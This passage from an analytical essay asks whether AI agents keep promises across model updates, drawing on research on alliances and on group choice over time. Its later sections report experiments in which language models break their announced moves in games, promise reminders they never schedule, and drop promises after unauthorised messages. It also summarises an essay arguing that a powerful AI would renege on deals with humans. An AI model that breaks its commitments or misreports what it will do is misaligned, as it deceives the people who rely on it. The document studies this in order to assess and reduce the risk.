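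If the result holds, counting leaders is the wrong way to estimate the risk to a promise, because h would be only about half the rate at which leaders change. The value of r would depend heavily on the institutions that a new coalition inherits. However, the study is observational, and a coup or revolution may come when a country's enemies, finances and alliances are all changing. Statistical controls can only partly separate these influences.

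Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test to four areas. Alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly and economic sanctions fitted the earlier pattern, in which new coalitions change policy more in nondemocracies than in democracies. Leeds and Mattes attribute the difference to how democracies select leaders, which gives a new government less reason to change course, and to democratic rules for making policy, which give it less opportunity.

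Trade policy was an exception, since democracies as well as nondemocracies were more likely to change it when a new coalition took over. One plausible reason is that a tariff benefits particular industries directly, whereas an alliance protects the whole country. A new government backed by different industries therefore has a strong motive to change tariffs, even in a democracy. If so, a promise is least safe when it determines which members of the coalition benefit financially.

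### Why broad coalitions overlap

In contrast, an earlier study by McGillivray and Smith (2004) found that trade stayed fairly constant after a change of leader in democracies and fell after one in autocracies. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because McGillivray and Smith counted every new leader, including those from the same party, while Leeds and Mattes looked at new coalitions, which are more likely to bring new policies. McGillivray and Smith also found that if trade with an autocracy had already collapsed, a new leader tended to restore it, as their theory of leader-specific punishment predicts.

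Rosendorff and Smith (2015), in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*, suggest why democracies might be steadier. In their model, a country has three districts, each with its own industry. An autocrat needs the support of one district and a democratic leader needs two. Each leader sets tariffs to benefit the supporting districts, whose residents gain from protection as producers but lose from higher prices as consumers.

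In an example with invented supply and demand curves, the autocrat's best policy is a tariff of 70% for the favoured industry and 40% for the other two. The democrat's is 40% for the two favoured industries and 16% for the third. If a new autocrat backed by a different district takes over, the old favourite's tariff falls from 70% to 40%, another industry's rises from 40% to 70%, and the old and new coalitions have no members in common. If a democratic coalition of districts 1 and 2 gives way to one of districts 1 and 3, district 2's tariff falls from 40% to 16% and district 3's rises from 16% to 40%. District 1 keeps its 40% because it is in both coalitions, and any two majorities of three districts must share at least one district.

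In this example, tariffs change somewhat less in the democracy, by 24 points compared with 30. Overlap between the old and new coalitions does more to protect a promise that benefits a district in both, but it doesn't protect one that benefits a district the new coalition has dropped.

Rosendorff and Smith tested the model on disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) between 1995 and 2008. Such disputes are rare, with 268 cases in about 230,000 observations, each covering one possible complainant, one possible defendant and one year. Where leaders depend on the smallest coalitions, a change of leader made a state about eight times as likely to file a complaint and about three times as likely to face one. Where leaders depend on large coalitions, a change of leader roughly halved the chance of filing a complaint and had little effect on the chance of facing one.

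The eightfold rise starts from a very low base. When neither had a new leader, states with the largest coalitions were about 18 times as likely to file a complaint as those with the smallest, so they still filed more often overall. A complaint is also an imperfect sign that the state filing it has broken a promise, because that state may be enforcing someone else's promise, so the figures for defendants are closer to the question here.

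The study's finding on leaders and coalitions goes against the alliance research. Rosendorff and Smith expected new coalitions to cause more disputes than new leaders with the same supporters, but when they tested this with the CHISOLS data, they could not tell the two effects apart in any of their models.

### Troops and weapons

Sending soldiers to another country's war is a burdensome commitment that a government must keep renewing. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won Spain's election in March 2004 after promising to withdraw Spanish troops from Iraq, and brought home 1,300 soldiers within two months.

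*Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) examined 143 contributions of troops to operations led by another state. Nineteen ended in defection, usually because the contributor left before the operation was over. A change of leader during the contribution raised the chance of defection by about 10 percentage points. In a comparison that paired each of the 33 contributions with a change of leader to a similar one without, the chance of defection differed by between 11 and 28 points, depending on the controls.

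They also estimated how the risk varied with the type of government and whether the country held a national election during its contribution. The table gives the predicted chance of defection for an otherwise typical contribution.

| Contributor | Same leader | New leader |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no election | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Democracy, election | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Nondemocracy, no election | 5.9% | 13.1% |
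| Nondemocracy, election | 2.8% | 6.2% |

A new leader roughly doubles the risk of defection in every row of the table. In a democracy, an election triples the risk even if the leader stays in power. In 1993, for example, the Australian government insisted on withdrawing early from Somalia so that the opposition could not use the mission against it in the coming election. A government can therefore break a promise merely because it might lose power. But the model behind the table fits fourteen variables to nineteen defections, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

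Pilster and colleagues could not test whether new coalitions mattered more than new leaders, because only two democracies in their data had changed coalition and then withdrawn. Their main case study suggests that a change of leader alone can lead a state to withdraw. Australia had four prime ministers, all from the Liberal Party, while its troops were in Vietnam. The first two wanted to fight communism far from Australian territory. The third, John Gorton, doubted that Australia was strong enough for this and announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969. South Korea, which Park Chung-hee ruled throughout, stayed until the United States ceased operations in 1973. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea also earned a good deal of money from taking part.

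Pilster and colleagues give three reasons why a successor might withdraw where the predecessor would not. The new leader may want different things, may be less hopeful after reading the same reports, and may have less to lose by admitting that the policy has failed. Only the first reason has to do with interests, and the other two would apply to any successor who had no part in the original decision. Pilster and colleagues also acknowledge that a failing operation may both bring down leaders and drive away contributors.

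Arms sales are a useful check because the expected effect did not appear there. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, asked whether countries order fewer weapons from their existing suppliers after a change of leader. He expected suppliers to be wary of a leader whose intentions they did not know. He compared orders for major weapons between the same pairs of countries in years after a change and in other years, from 1950 to 2022. A new leader had no detectable effect. A new coalition lowered the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points, but that estimate was statistically significant only in the model with every control. The effect was no larger in autocracies, including those where one person held most of the power.

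Mehrl suggests that suppliers keep selling because weapons give them influence over the buyer, and they may especially want to influence a new leader. If so, the counterpart's own interests can sustain a relationship through a change of government. The result shows that suppliers are often willing to keep dealing with a buyer under a new leader. It doesn't show that new leaders keep old promises, since each order is a new agreement.

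### Are democracies less reliable allies?

Democracies replace their leaders often and on a schedule. Gartzke and Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that this regular turnover makes democracies less dependable allies, because a government may feel less bound by its predecessor's promises. The argument matters for AI because scheduled replacement is normal for AI systems too.

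The finding by Leeds and colleagues is the most direct reply. If new coalitions in democracies don't end alliances early, having them more often should do no harm. Leeds and Savun likewise found that the risk of violation was 55% lower when the members were democracies. Democracies may also be choosier about what they promise. *Careful Commitments*, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, connects democracies' reliability with how they design their alliances. If democracies are choosier, part of their good record comes from that selectiveness and would not carry over to an AI system that makes promises freely.

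The two sides are partly measuring different things, the risk at each change of government and the risk over the whole life of a promise. Suppose a democracy changes coalition three times in ten years, with a 5% chance of breaking an alliance each time, and an autocracy changes leader once, with a 15% chance. The alliance has an 86% chance of surviving the decade with the democracy and an 85% chance with the autocracy, even though the democracy is only a third as likely to break it at any one change.

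The results on troop withdrawals are similar. In the table, a democracy that holds an election and changes leader has a 5.1% chance of defecting, and a nondemocracy that does neither has a 5.9% chance. Pilster and colleagues conclude that the democratic advantage largely disappears in electoral periods. I think the replies make the stronger case on alliances. They show that some institutions can keep r low enough to offset a high h, but not that frequent change is harmless in general.

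### What may carry over to AI agents

The distinction between a new leader and a new coalition probably applies best to AI systems. If A's developer replaces one module with a faster one that serves the same purposes, the change resembles Brown succeeding Blair. If the new module gives more weight to short-term profit, the change is closer to Cameron succeeding Brown, even if the product keeps its name and version number. Telling B whose interests the new version serves is then more useful than telling it that the version has changed. The distinction has limits, though, because a successor with the same backers may still judge the situation differently, as happened when Australia withdrew from Vietnam.

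Applying the distinction to AI requires an equivalent of party membership that B can observe before the promise falls due. This could be the training objective, the standing instructions or who pays for the agent. Without such a marker, B could identify a realignment only from a change in A's behaviour, and by then A might already have reneged.

Coalitions within an AI system can also overlap, and the minimum overlap can be calculated. If a system has n parts and every decision needs the agreement of m of them, any two governing coalitions share at least 2m − n parts. For A, where any two of three modules can decide, the minimum is one. With five modules and a rule that four must agree, it is three. So if two of A's modules voted for the promise, no majority can cancel it until at least one of those two switches its vote or the developer replaces one of them. An agent with a single dominant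 module lacks this protection.

The evidence that slow procedures protect promises is mixed. Leeds and Mattes attribute democracies' consistency partly to such procedures. But Leeds and Savun found that alliances in formally ratified treaties were no less likely to end in violation than those in simpler agreements, although members renegotiated them less often. Requiring approval for updates to A may therefore do little to protect an old promise if the people who approve them have no stake in it.

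Democracies have other sources of stability with no obvious counterpart inside an AI agent. Parties compete for many of the same voters, which gives a new government reason to resemble the old one. Courts and legislatures can obstruct a leader who wants to abandon a treaty. A's developer, however, may face similar constraints if it has to keep the same customers from one version to the next or if B can sue.

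The pace of change also differs. An agent that its developer updates every quarter would go through 37 updates in the 9.3 years that the average alliance lasted. The percentages for states therefore cannot be used as h and r without adjustment.

The biggest difference is that one developer may be able to replace all of A's modules at once, along with the voting rule and the instructions. The overlap formula assumes that the n parts stay in place while coalitions form and dissolve among them, and a full replacement violates that assumption. In these studies, democracies were steadier because their leaders needed the support of more groups. The equivalent for A is the number of independent parties who must consent before anyone can change it. If only one party must consent, A is comparable to an autocracy, however many of its modules vote.

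## How the balance shifts when no part is replaced

A may break its promise to B even if its developer agrees to leave it untouched until it has delivered. The same modules with the same goals can promise one thing and later decide on another, because the method that combines them may favour different modules on different dates. B would not see a new version number as a warning. The survival formula leaves out this risk, so with no updates, when n is zero, it overestimates the promise's probability of survival as 1.

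### Modules with unequal patience

Suppose for now that A has only two modules, with equal weights, and chooses the option with the higher average value across them. The impatient module multiplies a payoff's value by 0.5 for each period of delay, and the patient one multiplies it by 0.9. The table shows the value of a payoff of 1 after each delay.

| Delay in periods | Impatient module | Patient module | A's average |
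|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 |

A has a block of computing time that B wants in period 3. Keeping it for B will earn A 1.3 in that period, while selling it to someone else in period 2 would earn 1. In period 0, waiting is worth 1.3 × 0.427 = 0.555 to A and selling is worth 0.53, so A sincerely promises to wait. In period 2, selling is worth 1 and waiting is worth only 1.3 × 0.70 = 0.91, so A sells and B loses the 4 it spent preparing.

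The impatient module prefers selling throughout, and the patient one prefers waiting. But in period 0 the impatient module would lose only 0.09 by waiting, while the patient one would gain 0.14. In period 2 the loss is 0.35 and the gain 0.17. The impatient module opposes a distant promise only weakly because it gives distant payoffs so little weight.

A breaks its promise only if the reward for waiting is between 1.24 and 1.43. In period 0 it promises to wait for anything above 1.24, but in period 2 it waits only for more than 1.43. If both dates were far in the future, A would promise to wait for anything above about 1.11, because the patient module would dominate the average, but when the time came it would still wait only for more than 1.43. A longer horizon therefore widens the range of rewards for which A makes a promise and then breaks it, even if its developer never updates it.

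Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that this happens whenever a group's members share a utility function, discount at different constant rates and choose by a weighted average. Such a group is present-biased, meaning it favours the earlier of two payoffs when both are close and becomes more patient as both get further away. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a payoff t periods away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to model people who give in to immediate temptation.

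Their main theorem also covers other ways of combining preferences. It applies when all members judge the same stream of payoffs and a smooth utility function represents the group's choices. The group respects unanimity if it prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. It is time consistent, in their sense, if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both are delayed by one period, and does not depend on periods in which the two are identical. Jackson and Yariv proved that if no two members have the same discount factor, only a dictatorship, in which the group always follows one member's preferences, meets both requirements.

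When A chooses between two single payoffs, it can avoid the problem by using one discount factor that lies between those of its modules. With a factor of 0.7, it would value waiting at 0.91 times as much as selling on every date, so it would never have made the promise to B. But this approach can fail when payoffs arrive over several periods. In an example based on one in the paper, one module cares only about the first period, another values all periods equally, and the group uses a factor of 0.5. One plan pays 10, 10 and 10 over three periods, and the other pays 11, 4 and 16. Both modules prefer the second plan, the first module by 11 to 10 and the other by 31 to 30. Using its factor, the group values the plans at 17.5 and 17, so it picks the first plan against the preference of both modules.

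The theorem does not apply if all the modules have the same discount factor, even if they want different things. It also does not apply if there are only two periods. Jackson and Yariv suggest that in other cases, a group that wants to avoid both dictatorship and reversals may need some way to commit itself.

### Keeping a promise by changing the weights

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) argue that, despite the theorem, a group can also keep to its plans without a dictator by giving up time invariance, the requirement that it rank future payoffs in the same way on every date. They call a group time consistent if the plan it prefers today is still the one it prefers tomorrow. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires time invariance.

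To do so, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor in every period and rescale the weights so they add up to 1. In the example, the modules start with equal weights. By period 2, the impatient module's weight has fallen to 0.24 and the patient module's has risen to 0.76. Waiting is then worth 1.3 × (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.9) = 1.05, which is more than the 1 from selling, so A keeps its promise.

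A keeps its promise only if control gradually passes to the patient module, and breaks it if the weights stay fixed, contrary to the usual assumption about stability. The impatient module's weight falls to 0.05 after five periods and to 0.003 after ten. A counterpart that took any change in the weights as a bad sign would be wrong in this case.

Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of her share than the patient one. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what is left equally again, taking savings from the patient twin. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair and want the original division to stand. They think time invariance is more realistic when successive groups make the decisions, such as generations deciding how much oil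 to extract, because each group applies its own views.

An AI agent could behave like either planner. If software calls A's modules afresh each period and averages their answers with fixed weights, A behaves like the planner who divides the money again. To behave like the other planner, A needs a record of when it made the plan and what the weights were then. Its external state could hold that record, but a developer would have to think to put it there.

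The experimental evidence concerns people. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked participants to choose payoffs for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that participants made each choice only once, so the experiment could not show whether people would abandon a plan after carrying out the first part. The objection is sound, and it also applies to any test of an AI agent that only asks it to compare near and distant payoffs.

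Progress on a task can also shift preferences. *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* models two partners who contribute effort to a joint project and must agree on its size. As the work advances, the more efficient partner comes to prefer a smaller project and the less efficient partner a larger one. If two of A's modules shared the work in this way, one could stop supporting a promise to B about the project's size merely because the work had advanced.

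### Owners with unequal beliefs

An agent may serve several principals, the people or organisations whose goals it pursues, and they may disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how such an agent should balance their goals. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off, with each principal judging by its own beliefs.

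He proved that the agent must evaluate each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability the principal gave to everything the agent has since observed. The principal who forecasts better therefore gains influence over what the agent does, as well as over what it expects.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet, because it treats both colours alike.

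Both principals prefer the bet only because both expect to win. The bet produces a total value of 30 whatever the colour, while an equal split would produce 40. A Pareto-optimal policy in this sense is one all the principals would accept at the start, but it may leave them worse off on average.

Suppose A has two owners with equal starting weights. The first thinks demand for computing will rise in any given quarter with probability 0.9, and the second thinks 0.3. If demand rises, their weights go from 0.5 each to 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. After a second rise they are 0.90 and 0.10. If demand didn't rise in the first quarter, the weights would shift much further the other way, leaving the first owner with only 0.125, because that owner had been so confident of a rise.

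Suppose also that delivering to B would leave the first owner worse off by 3 and the second better off by 6. At the starting weights, delivery is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to A, so A is inclined to deliver. After one rise in demand, it is worth 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 3 = −0.75, and A reneges. If B thinks a rise is as likely as not, B gives a promise due after one quarter a 0.5 chance of delivery, which is above the 0.4 that B needs. If B agrees with the first owner's forecast, the chance is 0.1, and B should refuse.

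A longer horizon can help B in this case. If delivery is due after two quarters and demand rises in only one of them, the weights end at 0.30 and 0.70, so A delivers. It reneges only if demand rises in both quarters. If the quarters are independent and B thinks demand has a 0.5 probability of rising in each, B should put the chance of delivery at 0.75.

When A reneges in this example, it is still following the rule its owners adopted on the first day, which fixed what A would do after every possible sequence of events. The promise to B was conditional from the start, but B saw only the starting weights and thought the promise was unconditional. To estimate the risk of A reneging, B would have needed to know the rule for changing the weights and what each owner had forecast.

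This rule resembles Millner and Heal's, except that the agent multiplies the weights by the probabilities of past observations instead of by discount factors. Under both rules, the agent keeps maximising the weighted sum it started with, and the weights that apply to its remaining decisions change as a result. An outsider who sees the weights change cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is abandoning its original plan or carrying it out.

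Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moved across a simulated frozen lake with two possible goals. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of moves would slip. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. The second principal had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so its weight relative to the first principal's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

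Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the second principal would expect at each step. The expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply, although the weights had been shifting since the first step. In a second run, on slippery ice, the first slip immediately reduced the first principal's weight to zero because that principal had considered a slip impossible. A counterpart that judged the agent by its movements would have had little warning in either run.

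A principal who has lost influence may want to end the arrangement. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on the principals remaining willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. The agent's owners can therefore have a commitment problem among themselves. If the loser can withdraw money or rewrite A's instructions, B has to worry about that as well as the shift in weights.

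The result also relies on the strong assumptions that each principal knows the policy and the others' beliefs, and still disagrees after learning them. If the principals share beliefs, the weights never change. Critch also points out that principals might misreport their beliefs to gain influence, and that a policy serving only one principal can be Pareto-optimal. The theorem therefore describes what well-informed principals might agree to, and gives little reason to expect an ordinary trained agent to shift its weights this way.

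### Votes that one module can decide

With its usual three modules, A decides by weighted majority rather than by averaging, and voting does not take into account the strength of each module's preference. In the choice between selling the computing time and waiting, no module's vote would change from one date to another, so time alone could not reverse the result.

Voting causes a different problem when there are three or more plans. Suppose A's first module counts only the first period, the second counts each period half as much as the one before, and the third counts all periods equally. Over the three periods, the first plan pays 10, 10 and 10, the second 11, 4 and 16, and the third 12, 4 and 13. The table shows each plan's value to each module.

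| Plan | First module | Second module | Third module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third modules prefer the second plan to the first. The first and second modules prefer the third plan to the second. The second and third modules prefer the first plan to the third, forming a cycle. Whichever plan A promises to follow, two of its modules would vote to replace it. Jackson and Yariv proved that such cycles exist when at least three members share a utility function, no majority shares a discount factor and there is no limit on the plans they can consider. Whether A keeps its promise then depends on who can call a new vote and which alternative they propose.

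In a vote, the weights matter only because they determine which combinations can reach a majority. *Voting Power* gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two can pass a proposal, so the member with 15% has as much power as the one with 48%. A's weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 work the same way. At 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, however, the first module decides everything alone.

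A large change in the weights may therefore have no effect, while a tiny one may change the agent greatly. In the table, the second and third modules favor delivering to B, and the first does not.

| Weights | Who can decide | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Any two modules | Delivers |
| 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | Any two modules | Delivers |
| 0.49, 0.26, 0.25 | Any two modules | Delivers |
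| 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 | First module alone | Reneges |
| 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | First module alone | Reneges |

The first module loses 95% of its weight between the first two rows without changing the outcome, but when it gains 0.02 between the third and fourth, the promise fails. The same small gain would protect the promise if the first module favored delivering and the other two did not. B therefore needs to know which modules support its promise and how close each of them is to a threshold, and it could not learn either from a report that the weights have "barely changed". Changing the majority that the rule requires can have the same effects without changing any weights.

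A can cross a threshold without anyone intervening. Suppose a controlling program multiplies each module's weight by the probability that module gave to the latest event, as in Critch's rule, and the modules give probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. After one such event, weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19, and any two modules can still decide together. After a second, the first module has 0.58 and can decide alone. B would see two similar adjustments, the first harmless and the second giving one module complete control.

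B would learn more about each module's influence from a record of how the modules have voted than from an index based on their weights. Standard indexes of voting power measure how often a module's vote would decide the outcome if all combinations of votes were equally likely. Under A's original weights, each module would be decisive half the time. But *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this assumption against data from American and European elections and rejected it. A's modules may not vote independently either, especially if they share a base model. If the second and third always agree, they win every vote with a combined weight of 0.60, and the first module never decides anything despite having the largest weight.

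### One network with several goals

Now suppose A is a single network whose prompt influences which of its goals governs its behaviour. It makes its promise in a sales conversation, where its instructions emphasise winning new partners. On the due date, an accounting program prompts the same network to cut costs and decide whether to release the benefit to B, so a different goal governs that decision.

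Let c be the probability that A decides whether to deliver in a context where another goal governs, and r the probability that this goal leads A to renege. If the original goal would always keep the promise, the probability of delivery is 1 − cr. With c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, it is 0.6, so B should accept. If r rises to 0.8, it falls to 0.36, and B should refuse. The formula does not include the number of updates or the time between promise and performance, so a promise due in an hour can be as risky as one due in a year if a different program will make the request. Shi and colleagues' models did what they had announced in one game but not in another, which shows that the setting can matter this much.

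B may be able to influence which of A's goals governs, for example by wording its request for delivery to resemble the original negotiation or by including the promise in the request. States offer no close parallel, because a foreign government can rarely choose which faction will answer its request. B's influence gives it some protection, but others who write to A's context may have the same influence and different interests.

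Context can also combine with the other mechanisms. A network might give more weight to the future when prompted for a long-term plan than when prompted for its next action. It would then make patient promises but act impatiently, as the averaging agent did, even without separate modules that have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. A small change in wording might also switch its goal while a long rewrite has no effect, much as a small reweighting can change the result of a vote while a large one leaves it the same.

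These models are analogies, because few real systems have explicit weights that anyone could read. The voting model fits best where a program counts the approvals of several models, since a developer can inspect the rule. The averaging model fits an agent designed to maximise a weighted sum of objectives. For a single network, weights and discount factors at most summarise its behaviour, and a different prompt may require a different summary. Such a network may not rank payoffs by any single utility function, in which case Jackson and Yariv's theorem does not apply to it. That should not reassure B, because the network would then be less predictable.

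If the version has not changed, a developer investigating a broken promise cannot find the cause by comparing versions. The developer can instead rerun the same version with the original prompt, the original weights or the date on which it made the promise, restoring one at a time. If restoring the prompt leads the agent to keep its promise, context is the likely cause. If restoring the date does so, the agent probably values waiting differently now that the temptation is close.

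## Whether AI agents keep promises, before and after a change of model

An update can break a promise only if the agent would otherwise have kept it, and in experiments language models often break promises even when nothing about them has changed.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

The nine models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* played six one-shot games with two to four other players. In one game, diners split the bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. In another, people fish in a lake that collapses if their total catch is too high. Each model saw the payoffs and everyone's announced moves, including the one the experimenters had assigned to it, and then chose its actual move in private. On average, the models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of scenarios.

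This doesn't mean that the models would break 57% of their promises to a customer. The experimenters went through every combination of announcements, and in some of them a model could do better by breaking its word without making the group worse off. For example, in a game about a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, a player who has promised to stay home can sometimes go without harming the group. Nobody had spent money relying on an announcement, and the models had no future dealings to protect. Even so, in the games with only two possible moves, the models broke their word more than 70% of the time when they could profit from it.

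GPT-5.1 then graded the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and found that in most of them the departing model did not acknowledge that it was breaking a promise. That looks more like choosing the move with the highest payoff and ignoring the promise than like deliberate betrayal. In the repeated games that Shi and colleagues ran, models usually planned their departures. But the experimenters had asked each model to write down privately both what it would announce and what it would do, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

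Five agents played each repeated game for ten rounds. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcements 15% of the time in one game and 97% in another. The rate ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Some of these rates changed with experience. In the game about the shared bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. In a game where one player must bear a cost for the whole group, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% by the fifth.

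The agents that improved had a memory of earlier rounds and of how much they trusted each other. A replacement without that memory might go back to behaving as agents did in the first round, when Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement it made in the shared-bill game. This is only an inference, because the experiment did not include such a reset.

An agent that often breaks its announcements can still be a good partner. In the shared-bill game, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Agents in its group earned 2.99 each, while the equally unreliable GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00.

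Models in mixed groups understood each other less well, because some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and persisted through ten rounds of play. A could have the same problem if its modules come from different developers. All three might vote to make B a promise, even though only one would later treat that vote as a reason to keep it. B would learn more from how each module voted when earlier promises came due than from their votes to make a new one.

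### Promises to colleagues and customers

Outside games, agents mostly promise small services. Tang and colleagues found that agents made some promises they had no means of keeping, and others they could have kept but did nothing to carry out. For example, an agent with a scheduling tool would promise a reminder and never schedule it. Every model they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, made some promises of the second kind. Telling the small models what their software could do nearly halved their failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. It is therefore safer to ask to see the scheduled task than to rely on the agent's word.

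An agent may also let the wrong person cancel its promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in a simulated company chat. In each episode, the assistant had promised an employee that it would do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. Someone then tried to cancel the promise. Only that employee, or someone the employee or company policy had authorised, had the right to release the assistant from it.

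The table shows how often each model made a mistake when its instructions did not say who could cancel.

| Model | Acted after the employee cancelled | Dropped the promise after an unauthorised message | Dropped it though nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
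| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column makes some models look worse than they were. One of the six kinds of request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, and some models reasonably asked for it instead of posting. This probably accounts for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17%. Llama's failures were mostly due to forgetting, since it failed to keep promises about as often when nobody had tried to cancel them.

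Wei and colleagues wrote the assistant's promise into every transcript themselves, in the same words, so each model had to handle a promise it had not made, much as a new version of A would. If A's developer replaced Qwen3.5-9B with the larger Qwen3.8-27B, A would stop ignoring B's cancellations, but outsiders would find it much easier to cancel a promise to B. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, 32% and 35%, so that score alone would not have shown this difference.

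Adding a paragraph to the instructions explaining who may cancel a promise reduced unauthorised releases from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It did much less to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. When the agents kept a written ledger of their own promises, four of the five models tested stopped making this mistake. Both the paragraph and the ledger are stored outside the model, so a developer could pass them on to the next model.

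### Would an AI keep a promise for its own sake?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that humans should not expect AI to have a sense of honour. The essay is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI. It says a reputation for honesty was valuable to people because they evolved in groups where they dealt with each other repeatedly. An instinctive dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an ability to work out when one's reputation was at stake. Training shapes an AI differently, the essay argues, and is unlikely to produce the same instinct.

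The essay considers a bargain in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe's resources. Once the AI is that powerful, nobody can punish it, so it has no practical reason to hand over that share. Even if the AI could bind itself, this would not help humans who couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The essay also argues that a weaker AI cannot necessarily bind the smarter one it becomes, just as most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

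The essay's objections apply less to ordinary agents. It concedes that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. A's developer will still need customers after the due date, so the argument about an AI beyond punishment does not apply. A also doesn't have to value promises for their own sake, as long as its training or its developer's interests lead it to deliver. The essay predicts that a trained respect for promises would turn into something strange and unhelpful in a superintelligence. That may be right, but it is little evidence of what happens when an agent moves from one model to a slightly better one.

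The experiments support the essay's doubts about honour. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 decisions in one game but in only 38% of decisions in another, so any respect it had for promises depended heavily on the setting. The essay's point about successors also applies to ordinary model updates. The new model did not make the promise, and only testing can show whether it will act as though bound by it.

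### What changes, and how often

Most agents run on models that another company hosts. The agent's developer can rewrite its instructions at any time, and the model's provider can make changes too. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to the services OpenAI sells to developers.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The model behind a name | In October 2026, the name chat-latest began to point to a newer model |
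| Default reasoning effort | Medium in GPT-5, none in GPT-5.1, medium again in GPT-5.5 |
| Handling of images | In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and advised customers to rerun their tests |
| Memory | Since October 2026, OpenAI's agent service has by default condensed an agent's context in the background |
| Tools | Since October 2026, developers have been able to replace an agent's tools during a session |
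| Modules | Since October 2026, developers have been able to add a model that approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools |

Some changes to an agent could affect its promises even if the model's weights stay the same. If a developer removes the scheduler, the agent can no longer keep promises that depended on it. If the developer adds a reviewing model, that model can veto an action the agent promised to take. Wei and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in smaller models had much the same effect as using a larger model, so a new default for reasoning effort could change which promises an agent drops.

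How often the model itself changes depends mainly on the developer's policy. It changes most often for developers who use chat-latest, which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest four times in the 155 days after May 5, 2026, or about once every 39 days. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products. A developer who moved to each new main GPT model would have changed models six times in the 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

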